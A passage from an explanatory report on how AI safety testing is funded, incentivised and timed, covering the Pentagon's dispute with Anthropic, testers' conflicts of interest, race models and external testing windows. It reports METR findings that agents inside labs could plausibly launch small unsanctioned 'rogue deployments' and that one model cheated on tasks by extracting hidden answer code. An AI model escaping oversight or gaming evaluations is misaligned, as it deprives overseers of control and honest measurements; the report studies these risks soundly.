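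The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. By September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

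On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court may well agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

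#### What the refusal cost

The contract was worth at most $200 million, about what Anthropic earned in a day in the third quarter. Wider losses, if there were any, did not stop the company from growing in the following quarter.

Anthropic still maintains that the exclusion cost it billions in lost business, but this is the company's own estimate and no court has confirmed it, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute, but its refusal may also have won it some customers and recruits. Nobody has measured either effect. Rao's worst case was never fully tested, because Lin suspended the broadest measures about a month after Hegseth announced them. The same refusal might have cost a company much more if it had lost in court or could not afford months of litigation.

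Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that the conflict could seriously harm its reputation however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

The effect on other developers could matter more than the effect on Anthropic. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. But OpenAI's Pentagon contracts also forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on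 Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the Pentagon evidently tolerates some limits from some suppliers. Perhaps OpenAI's wording leaves officials more room, or perhaps Anthropic was penalised mainly for arguing in public, as Lin's findings suggest.

### How much computing power goes to safety

Safety research also uses staff and chips that could have helped make the next product. OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for this research in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years, to a new Superalignment team. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would look for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. The promise was smaller than it sounded because it didn't include computing power OpenAI secured later. If OpenAI's total computing power grew tenfold, for example, the pledged amount would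 be only 2% of the new total.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune, citing unnamed sources, then reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never given it anything close to 20%. No reliable figure exists for what the team received, or for safety's share of OpenAI's computing today.

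Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work. The share was 12% for research that AI agents carried out. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a large model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). A low share therefore doesn't prove neglect, but the company chose the week and the categories, and one week may not be typical.

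If that week was typical, roughly $360 million of the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 went to safety research. That $360 million is about 2% of Anthropic's revenue. The draft prospectus included no figure for spending on safety research, and there is no reliable public count of the Anthropic employees who work on it.

To double the $360 million it spent on computing power for safety in that half-year, Anthropic would have had to take computing power from something else. Each dollar of computing power that served paying customers brought in almost $7 of revenue, so moving $360 million from customers to safety would have cost about $2.5 billion in sales if revenue fell in proportion. Taking the same amount from research on new models would not have reduced sales immediately, but it might have delayed the next model.

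Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models whether an AI company should take computing power for safety research from its customers or from its capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but also postpones better services for customers, so cutting research is not always the smaller sacrifice. In one simulation, the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, and an early shift of computing power from customers to safety reduces it to 51%. Among the plans Gan tested, also cutting capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These percentages depend on an assumed starting risk and are not forecasts. If the model is right, customers' computing power could support much of the useful safety work, but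 a company that needs revenue has the strongest reason to protect that share.

Outsiders cannot check any of these shares. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that developers regularly report how much computing power goes to AI development, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures.

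## How safety research groups and outside testers pay their way

The companies that outside auditors and evaluators examine have far more money than anyone else who might pay them, but testing groups disagree about whether to take it. METR refuses payment from developers, while Apollo Research, which also tests frontier models, asks for the market rate.

### Donations

METR studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It relies on donations from foundations, pooled charitable funds and individuals, and earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it evaluates their models without charge.

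METR said in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. Anthropic spent that amount on compute every three and a half hours in the third quarter of that year. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that fundraising limits hiring to some degree because pay at AI companies has risen so steeply.

METR has become stricter about its donors. Barnes described an earlier rule that allowed gifts from AI companies' employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept large amounts of free model use from developers for evaluations and other research. Barnes named this as one of METR's conflicting incentives.

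### Selling services

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own goals while appearing to follow its developer's. It began as a charitable project with $1,535,480 in start-up money from a large American grantmaker, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a PBC because a non-profit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y but did not publish the amount. The new company bought the intellectual property it needed from the non-profit at a price set by an outside valuer, so that investors would not get donor-funded work for free.

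Apollo Research now sells Watcher, a product that monitors AI agents for the businesses that build or use them. It also wants to be paid for evaluations. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that testing should become an established industry in which clients pay testers a fair fee. Apollo refuses fees that depend on a test's outcome and takes no grants or investments from organisations it tests. Staff with a financial interest in a developer do not take part in evaluating that developer.

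These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular result, but Apollo still has an interest in being hired again. Watcher creates the opposite incentive, since a company that sells protection against misbehaving agents benefits when businesses worry about them. Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The other two directors can presumably outvote him on ordinary business.

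### Government funding

The UK AI Security Institute tests models for the British government. In October 2025, its parent department, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for it in that financial year and £60 million in each of the next four, enough to maintain its existing work until 2030. A year later the Treasury added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spends the extra money over the same four years, its budget will average £90 million a year.

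A government tester doesn't need developers as customers. UK AISI argues that this gives independent evaluations legitimacy, partly because the tester can choose which risks to examine. But ministers also want AI companies to invest in their country. The Treasury's announcement included a new biosecurity laboratory, separate from the institute, which will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The government that funds the institute has reasons to stay on good terms with both companies, though this doesn't show that the institute is lenient with either.

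### Investors who wait

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company Sutskever co-founded, depends entirely on investors' money while it postpones products. Its first round in 2024 raised over $1 billion, all in cash rather than cloud computing credits, according to Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* reported that SSI then raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. It had about 20 employees at the time, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. That valuation, about $1.6 billion per employee, rested mostly on Sutskever's reputation, so few other research groups could raise money this way.

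SSI has no customers to lose, so it can keep testing for as long as its money lasts. It then has to persuade investors again, and its costs are rising. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia bought a substantial stake, which SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total raised at $7 billion and suggested that a first product might be close. If SSI sells a model before building the superhuman system it promised, it will be following OpenAI and Anthropic, which also put off selling products at first.

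### When the tested company pays, chooses and controls access

Suppose a testing firm charges a developer $500,000 for an evaluation and expects four more contracts at the same price. If a harsh report ended the relationship, the firm would lose $2 million in expected revenue. This gives the firm a financial reason to be lenient even if the developer never asks it to be.

When developers choose their own testers, the results can be biased even if every tester is honest. Some testers have a higher threshold than others for calling a model dangerous. If developers tend to rehire testers whose reports cause them less trouble, lenient testers will grow at the expense of strict ones. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are AI developers, endorses outside assessments "where appropriate", but in practice the developer usually decides when they are appropriate.

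A developer can also influence an evaluation by limiting what the tester sees. A tester who has only a few days with a model, or cannot read its reasoning, may miss signs of danger and truthfully report finding none. METR's experience suggests that developers' control of access matters even when they don't pay the tester. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning and a good deal of confidential information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

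The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have left the project without the public finding out, and they could remove confidential details about themselves. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had affected how it designed the project and which deletions it contested. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions.

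METR stands by those conclusions, and its openness about the compromises is a reason to trust it. But readers can't judge how much the omitted material mattered. If a group that takes no fees makes concessions to keep its access, a group that also depends on developers for revenue probably faces more pressure to make them.

### The Gujarat experiment

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a controlled experiment on who pays pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, though nobody has run one on who pays AI testers. They published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. State rules required heavily polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

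The economists worked with the regulator on 473 factories over two years. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system:

- The economists assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Engineers from independent technical colleges repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements soon afterwards. The economists called these back-checks.
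- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched the back-checks.

The old system gave mostly false reassurance. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were writing down whatever number would pass.

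Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a limit. The improvement remained when the economists compared reports by the same auditors under both systems, so it didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the reduction.

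### How far the result applies to AI

The finding about incentives probably applies to AI testers too. The same auditors in Gujarat gave different answers when someone other than the firms they audited chose them, paid them and checked their work, and there is no obvious reason why AI testers would behave differently. AI testers may be less corrupt, since many took up the work because they worry about AI. But METR's account shows that sincere people also adjust what they publish when they need a company's cooperation.

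Back-checks are harder to interpret in AI. An engineer can compare a second reading from a factory chimney with a legal limit, but most dangerous abilities in AI models have no agreed limit. If one tester finds that a model can help make a pathogen and another finds that it can't, the second may have had less skill or time. However, a developer can store an exact copy of a model, so a second team can repeat a test on the same system, whereas a factory's emissions change from week to week.

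Random assignment also works better in a large market. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, whereas AI has a handful of frontier developers and perhaps a few groups able to test their most capable models, so any tester would soon be assigned to the same developer again. A random draw might also give a biological test to a group that specialises in testing models for scheming.

The largest difference is legal. Gujarat's factories had to accept an audit, and the regulator could punish or close those that broke pollution limits, which is presumably why more honest reports led to lower emissions. A developer that takes part voluntarily can withdraw if it dislikes its assigned tester. The experiment also tested its changes as a package, so it can't show how well central payment would work on its own. That is a problem for AI policy because most proposals would adopt only one or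 two of the changes.

### Proposed remedies

When a pooled fund pays for testing, no developer pays directly for the test of its own model. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a small existing example, a fund of over $10 million that leading AI developers and philanthropic partners set up in 2023. The fund chose its latest projects from more than 100 proposals. However, it pays for research and doesn't commission a test of each new model.

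A larger pool would cost the industry little. If Anthropic alone contributed 0.1% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, the pool would receive about $68 million a year, more than four times what METR sought for its three lines of work. Governing the pool would be harder, because a fund that developers can leave at any time would still depend on their goodwill.

Paying testers centrally would do little to stop developers from choosing lenient ones unless someone else also made the choice. A regulator could assign testers, perhaps at random from those qualified for a particular kind of risk. In September 2026, six AI companies promised the White House that they would work with an "independent external auditor", according to CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement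 will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat.

Accreditation is a lighter option, in which a public authority decides who is fit to do the checking. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Unlike the other remedies, this gives developers a reason to accept scrutiny.

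But the certifiers would compete, and a developer would prefer the least demanding one that still brought legal protection. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to win business. These would have to be strong, because under Gujarat's old system, the regulator had licensed the auditors who wrote the false reports.

Fixed access rights would address the pressure METR described. The rules would state in advance what a tester may see and publish, so that a tester could not lose access to the next model for writing a critical report. METR wants clearer standards for what developers must disclose to assessors and to the public. Apollo Research goes further and wants evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face hack, which arose much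 earlier in development. But evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for months may become reluctant to embarrass them, so this would work best if evaluators moved between companies and someone other than the developers paid their salaries.

Testers also need some privacy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation is hard to trust fully if the evaluators lack privacy. A developer that can see every question a tester asks could train its next model to answer those questions well without making the model any safer.

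Fixed access rights look like the most urgent of these remedies, because a tester with secure funding but no access can do very little. They are also the hardest to create without a law, since a developer that grants access voluntarily can usually withdraw it.

### Donors whose wealth is in AI companies

A charity that refuses developers' money can still depend on their success if its donors have invested in them. In 2021 Anthropic announced its first large funding round, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The other investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief Eric Schmidt. All three are also major donors to research. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, and Schmidt Sciences also supports METR. Moskovitz is the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which helped start Apollo.

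Anthropic's listing could greatly increase this kind of funding. The company has promised to put at least 5% of its shares into a fund for the public benefit, and its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. At the listing valuation of about $1.5 trillion, 5% of the stock is worth $75 billion. The founders' pledge would add $12 billion for every 1% of the company they collectively own. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, but 1% of the $75 billion would pay for METR's three lines of work for 50 years.

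Research groups that hope for such grants might avoid criticising Anthropic, or choose topics that its founders find interesting. They might also hesitate to support rules that would reduce the company's value. If a damaging report lowered Anthropic's share price by 10%, the $75 billion fund would lose $7.5 billion, some of which might have gone to the group that wrote the report. The whole field's budget could come to depend on AI share prices.

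Defenders of these donors can point out that many funded AI safety research before AI made them richer, and that hardly anyone else offers as much money. A founder who gives away 80% of a fortune also has less to gain from protecting the share price than one who keeps it all, though 20% of several billion dollars is still a strong interest. METR's record gives this defence some support, because it has taken money linked to early Anthropic investors and still reported that agents inside Anthropic and its rivals could plausibly go rogue on a small scale.

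The way money is given affects how independent the recipient can be. A foundation that sells its Anthropic shares and invests in other things no longer loses money when the company does badly. A large one-off gift leaves a charity freer than annual grants do, because the charity doesn't have to keep asking for money. METR's ban on gifts from AI companies' employees would rule out direct donations from founders who still work at Anthropic but, as written, would not stop donations from a former employee or an outside investor whose fortune consists of Anthropic shares.

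## Why competing companies test less than they would alone

Even a well-funded, independent tester has to stop at some point, and the developer usually decides when. Economists treat this as a choice about whether to test for one more week. Another week uncovers faults that the company can fix, which lowers the model's expected harm (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability). But the company also loses a week of sales and perhaps part of its lead. It does best to keep testing while the gain from another week exceeds the loss, and to stop when the two are equal.

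### One company choosing when to stop

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new model would cause $1.6 billion of expected harm if the company released it untested, and each week of testing halves whatever harm remains. The first week removes $800 million, the second $400 million, and the next five $200 million, $100 million, $50 million, $25 million and $12.5 million. Each week of delay costs $15 million in lost sales. A company that had no rivals and paid for all the harm would test for six weeks, because a seventh would cost $15 million and remove only $12.5 million of harm.

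Now suppose the company pays for only a tenth of the harm. A third week of testing saves it $20 million, but a fourth would save it only $10 million, so it stops after three. The three weeks it skips would have cost it $45 million and prevented $175 million of harm in total.

Then a rival prepares to release a similar model. Each week of delay now also costs the company $45 million in customers who go to the rival and stay there, which raises the weekly cost to $60 million. A company that pays for a tenth of the harm saves $80 million by testing for the first week. A second week would save it $40 million, which is less than the week would cost, so it tests for one week.

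| Invented example | No rival | Rival about to release |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays for all the harm | 6 weeks, $25 million of harm left | 4 weeks, $100 million left |
| Company pays for a tenth | 3 weeks, $200 million left | 1 week, $800 million left |

The company stops testing when s × g = c, where s is its share of the harm, g is the fall in expected harm from one more week, and c is the weekly cost. The effects of a small s and a large c multiply. In the example, the rival alone multiplies the remaining harm by four and the small share alone by eight, so together they multiply it by 32. The $45 million the company loses with its lead goes to the rival, so the rival's arrival is no reason for society to want less testing.

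### Harm that falls on outsiders

A sale has what economists call a negative externality when it harms people who took no part in it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a possible brake fault that led Volkswagen to recall more than 8,000 cars in 2018 and could have injured pedestrians as well as drivers. They expected AI to harm third parties too. For instance, if a court buys a biased tool for predicting reoffending, the harm falls on defendants rather than the court.

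Victims can sue, but a company can't pay out more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its assets would not cover the harm it might do, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that such a company has too little reason to take care. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing, so if it caused a disaster costing $15 trillion, its shareholders would bear at most a tenth of the loss.

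Compulsory insurance could help, because insurers would charge companies in advance for the harm they are expected to cause, and would charge careful companies less. This works only if insurers can tell how careful a company is, and some disasters might be too large for any insurer to cover.

A company that bears only part of the harm doesn't always release too early, because it also collects only part of the benefit. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that it chooses the right time if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, for example, the company collects a quarter of the total benefit, so it would need to bear a quarter of the harm. In the invented example, if each week of delay also cost customers $15 million, the best length of testing would fall from six weeks to five, which is still longer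 than the company's three.

### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which predates both OpenAI and Anthropic. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

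Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When it is high, the differences in capability between teams are usually larger than what any team could gain by cutting safety.

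Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety slightly is a little more likely to win, but if it would have won anyway, it has added risk for nothing. These two effects balance when safety equals the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams. If the result is above 1, every team chooses full safety. The paper has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With a maximum capability of 2, they give these chances of disaster:

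| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger. With five equal teams, each has only a one in five chance of winning, so the extra risk it takes by cutting safety will probably never matter, but cutting safety helps it overtake the others as much as it would with fewer teams. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

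More surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to gamble than one that doesn't know its own strength. When every team's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level according to its lead over the second team. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

Experiments give some support to the idea that weaker competitors take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played companies choosing between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the rules of the two-company game. A race lasts nine rounds on average, and the company that has made the most progress wins a prize of 100. Each unsafe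 choice adds to a risk that counts only against whoever is ahead, so the player who is behind has less to fear from it. A real company that is behind still has customers and a reputation to lose, so it may be more careful than these players.

*Racing to the Precipice* subtracts safety from capability, so care always slows a team down, and the paper's whole result depends on this assumption. In the model, teams also choose only once, and there are no customers, courts or later races to punish a careless winner.

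### When customers and courts reward care

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, although they also profit from being first. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, lawsuits and customers make failures expensive for the company itself. All three raise s in the stopping rule. Askell and colleagues considered these pressures weaker in AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is and few rules applied specifically to AI in 2019.

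Competition can even increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Those businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But the developer may invest too little, because it isn't fully paid for the value its safety work creates.

Safety and performance might also conflict less than *Racing to the Precipice* assumes, because the same extra weeks can make a model both safer and better. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, assumes that extra time does both and still finds that rivals release too early, because each fears that another will go first. If the first company to release wins 60% of the market, releasing becomes worthwhile once the model reaches two-thirds of the value at which a company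 without rivals would release it.

### Rivals who can respond to each other

Real companies release models repeatedly, so they can punish a careless rival later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two careful companies earn 10 each and two careless ones earn 4 each. If only one is careless, it earns 12 and the careful one earns nothing. In a single race, each company earns more by being careless, whatever the other does. In repeated races, a company that turns careless gains 2 immediately, but if its rival then stops being careful too, it earns 6 less in every later race. Staying careful therefore earns at least as much on average if the chance of another race is always at least 25%.

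Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make such cooperation easier: the companies trust each other, gain more when both are careful, suffer more when both are careless, gain little by cheating, and lose little when a rival cheats. The companies must also be able to see cheating, but a rival can't easily tell from outside whether a developer has cut a test short.

Profit-seeking companies might also slow down because a disaster would ruin them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If AI gets ahead of safety research, they risk a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Suppose racing would raise their profits by 10% a year, and keeping pace with safety research by 5%. Two companies that start level would then both earn more by keeping pace if racing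 carried a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 5% a year.

The companies race when the risk is low, and at least one of them holds back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a time, because a company that stops holding back can build a lead before its rival responds.

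*Racing to the Precipice* reaches a different conclusion, that knowledge is dangerous, because its teams choose once and use what they know only to decide how much risk to take. Companies in the newer model can use what they know to detect cheating and respond. This assumption is more realistic, since developers do watch and respond to each other's releases. But neither company in the newer model takes harm to outsiders into account, so a danger that didn't affect profits would not slow them.

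### What being first is worth

Choi and colleagues show how much testing depends on the advantage of being first. Suppose two companies have such similar models that both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 55% chance that they are unsafe. A safe model earns $1 billion per period if it has the whole market, and an unsafe one costs $1 billion in liability. Releasing without testing therefore loses $100 million on average, even with the whole market. One period of testing would reveal whether the models are safe.

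If the first company to release keeps 80% of the market instead of half, its advantage is worth $135 million on average. Both companies therefore release without testing, although both would earn more if both tested. If the first keeps only 65%, the advantage is worth $67.5 million. A company would then test if it expected its rival to test, but if it expected the rival to release, it would release too, because its half of the shared loss would be only $50 million. The paper calls this a race driven by fear of missing out. If the first keeps 60%, both companies test.

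Competition can instead delay releases when tests are poor and the companies' models are alike. Each company may wait for the other to release first so that it can learn from the other's failures, and they may release later than would maximise their joint profit.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the effect of this contest with the effect of ignoring harm to others. In its main scenario, three companies race towards AI that outperforms top human experts. Each accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the accumulated danger by about 8.3 percentage points. If one rule bound all three, 0.25 points would be enough. The contest accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points. But that 7.5 follows from an assumption rather than a measurement, because Gan set the contest's strength so that the companies would spend half their computing power on research.

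The scenario starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe. That chance would fall to 57% if one company slowed to the pace that would suit all three, and to 6% if all three slowed to it. When the starting chance is 25%, the contest accounts, on average, for less than half of the difference between racing and a common rule. The rest comes from the harm each company does to its rivals.

Having more competitors raises the total risk in Gan's main scenario, as it usually does in *Racing to the Precipice*. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, add that once there are more than a certain number of competitors, companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. This can happen because a company that stayed out would still face the danger its rivals create.

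### Which assumptions fit real companies

The advantage of being first is the easiest of these assumptions to check against evidence. Customers who pay by the token can switch to a better model at once, but they can also switch back. If most of them return when the delayed model arrives, the weekly cost in the first example is closer to $15 million than to $60 million. Anthropic's revenue kept growing while it held back Claude Mythos, but this is only weak evidence for a lower cost, because the company might not have had the computing capacity to serve many more customers.

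Choi and colleagues list reasons the advantage might last. Early users supply data that improves a model, and an assistant that has learned someone's habits is inconvenient to replace. A strong model also helps its developer build the next one, but this doesn't depend on release, because a developer can use a model internally while still testing it for the public.

Outsiders can count the leading developers and sometimes learn how long one kept a new capability private, but they can't observe enmity, and nobody can yet measure the chance of disaster. Gan cites scenarios and forecasts from 25% to 75%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a difference that large could decide whether companies race or hold back, so two executives who disagreed only about the risk could reach different conclusions about whether restraint is worthwhile.

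A developer could estimate the weekly gain from testing by checking its own records for the number of serious faults its testers found each week. If they found as many in the last week as in the first, and the first week was worth its cost, the developer stopped too soon unless delay had become more expensive.

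## From finished model to release: how testing is done and where time is cut

Developers rarely publish how many faults their testers find each week, so outsiders can't make that check. But system cards describe the steps between training and release, and some say how many days outside testers had. One of the more detailed is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations in April 2026.

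### Snapshots and automated tests

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, known as snapshots or checkpoints. Testers start with these copies because waiting for the finished model would delay the release. They also test a "helpful-only" version without safeguards to learn what the model could do for someone who got around them.

Automated tests are the quickest. A program gives the model hundreds or thousands of tasks and scores the answers, so a developer can repeat the tests on each new snapshot. Anthropic ran its automated tests for biological and chemical risks on several snapshots of Mythos Preview and reported the highest score among them.

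Writing tests that are hard enough takes much longer than running them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 35 tasks from a public set of hacking challenges. The model solved every task in all ten attempts, and Anthropic concluded that the set was no longer informative. A developer short of time can put off writing harder tests and keep reporting results from the old ones, and few readers of the system card would notice.

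Testers also have to check how the model got its answers. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, counting length in hours of human work. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, its estimate was about 11 hours. When it counted cheating as success, as a tester who looked only at the scores would have, the estimate rose above 270 hours. METR considered neither figure reliable.

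### Experts and human trials

In red teaming, experts try to make a model do something harmful. In an uplift trial, people attempt a task with the model's help, and the developer judges how much difference the model made. Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to use Mythos Preview to plan catastrophic scenarios, and none produced a plan without critical flaws.

Extra chips don't speed up exercises that depend on people, so Anthropic ran these on an earlier snapshot and relied on automated tests to confirm that the final model had similar abilities. This is reasonable if little changes late in training, but many of the automated tests had become too easy for the model, which made them less able to detect a change. A developer could also recruit fewer experts, or give them less time to learn how to get good results from the model, and still truthfully report that it ran a trial.

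### How long outside testers get

Outside testers usually work with a model over the internet, shortly before its release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that longer access lets testers design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that don't work and run them again. Longer access also takes up the developer's staff time and can interfere with the release schedule. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days of testing as appropriate for most serious risks. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside testers rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch.

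Most of the times in the table come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list the blogger miclchen compiled from system cards and testers' reports with research help from Claude. The last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time with the model |
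|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Not stated; recruitment began 7 months before release |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Experts recruited by OpenAI | About 10 weeks before release |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
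| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
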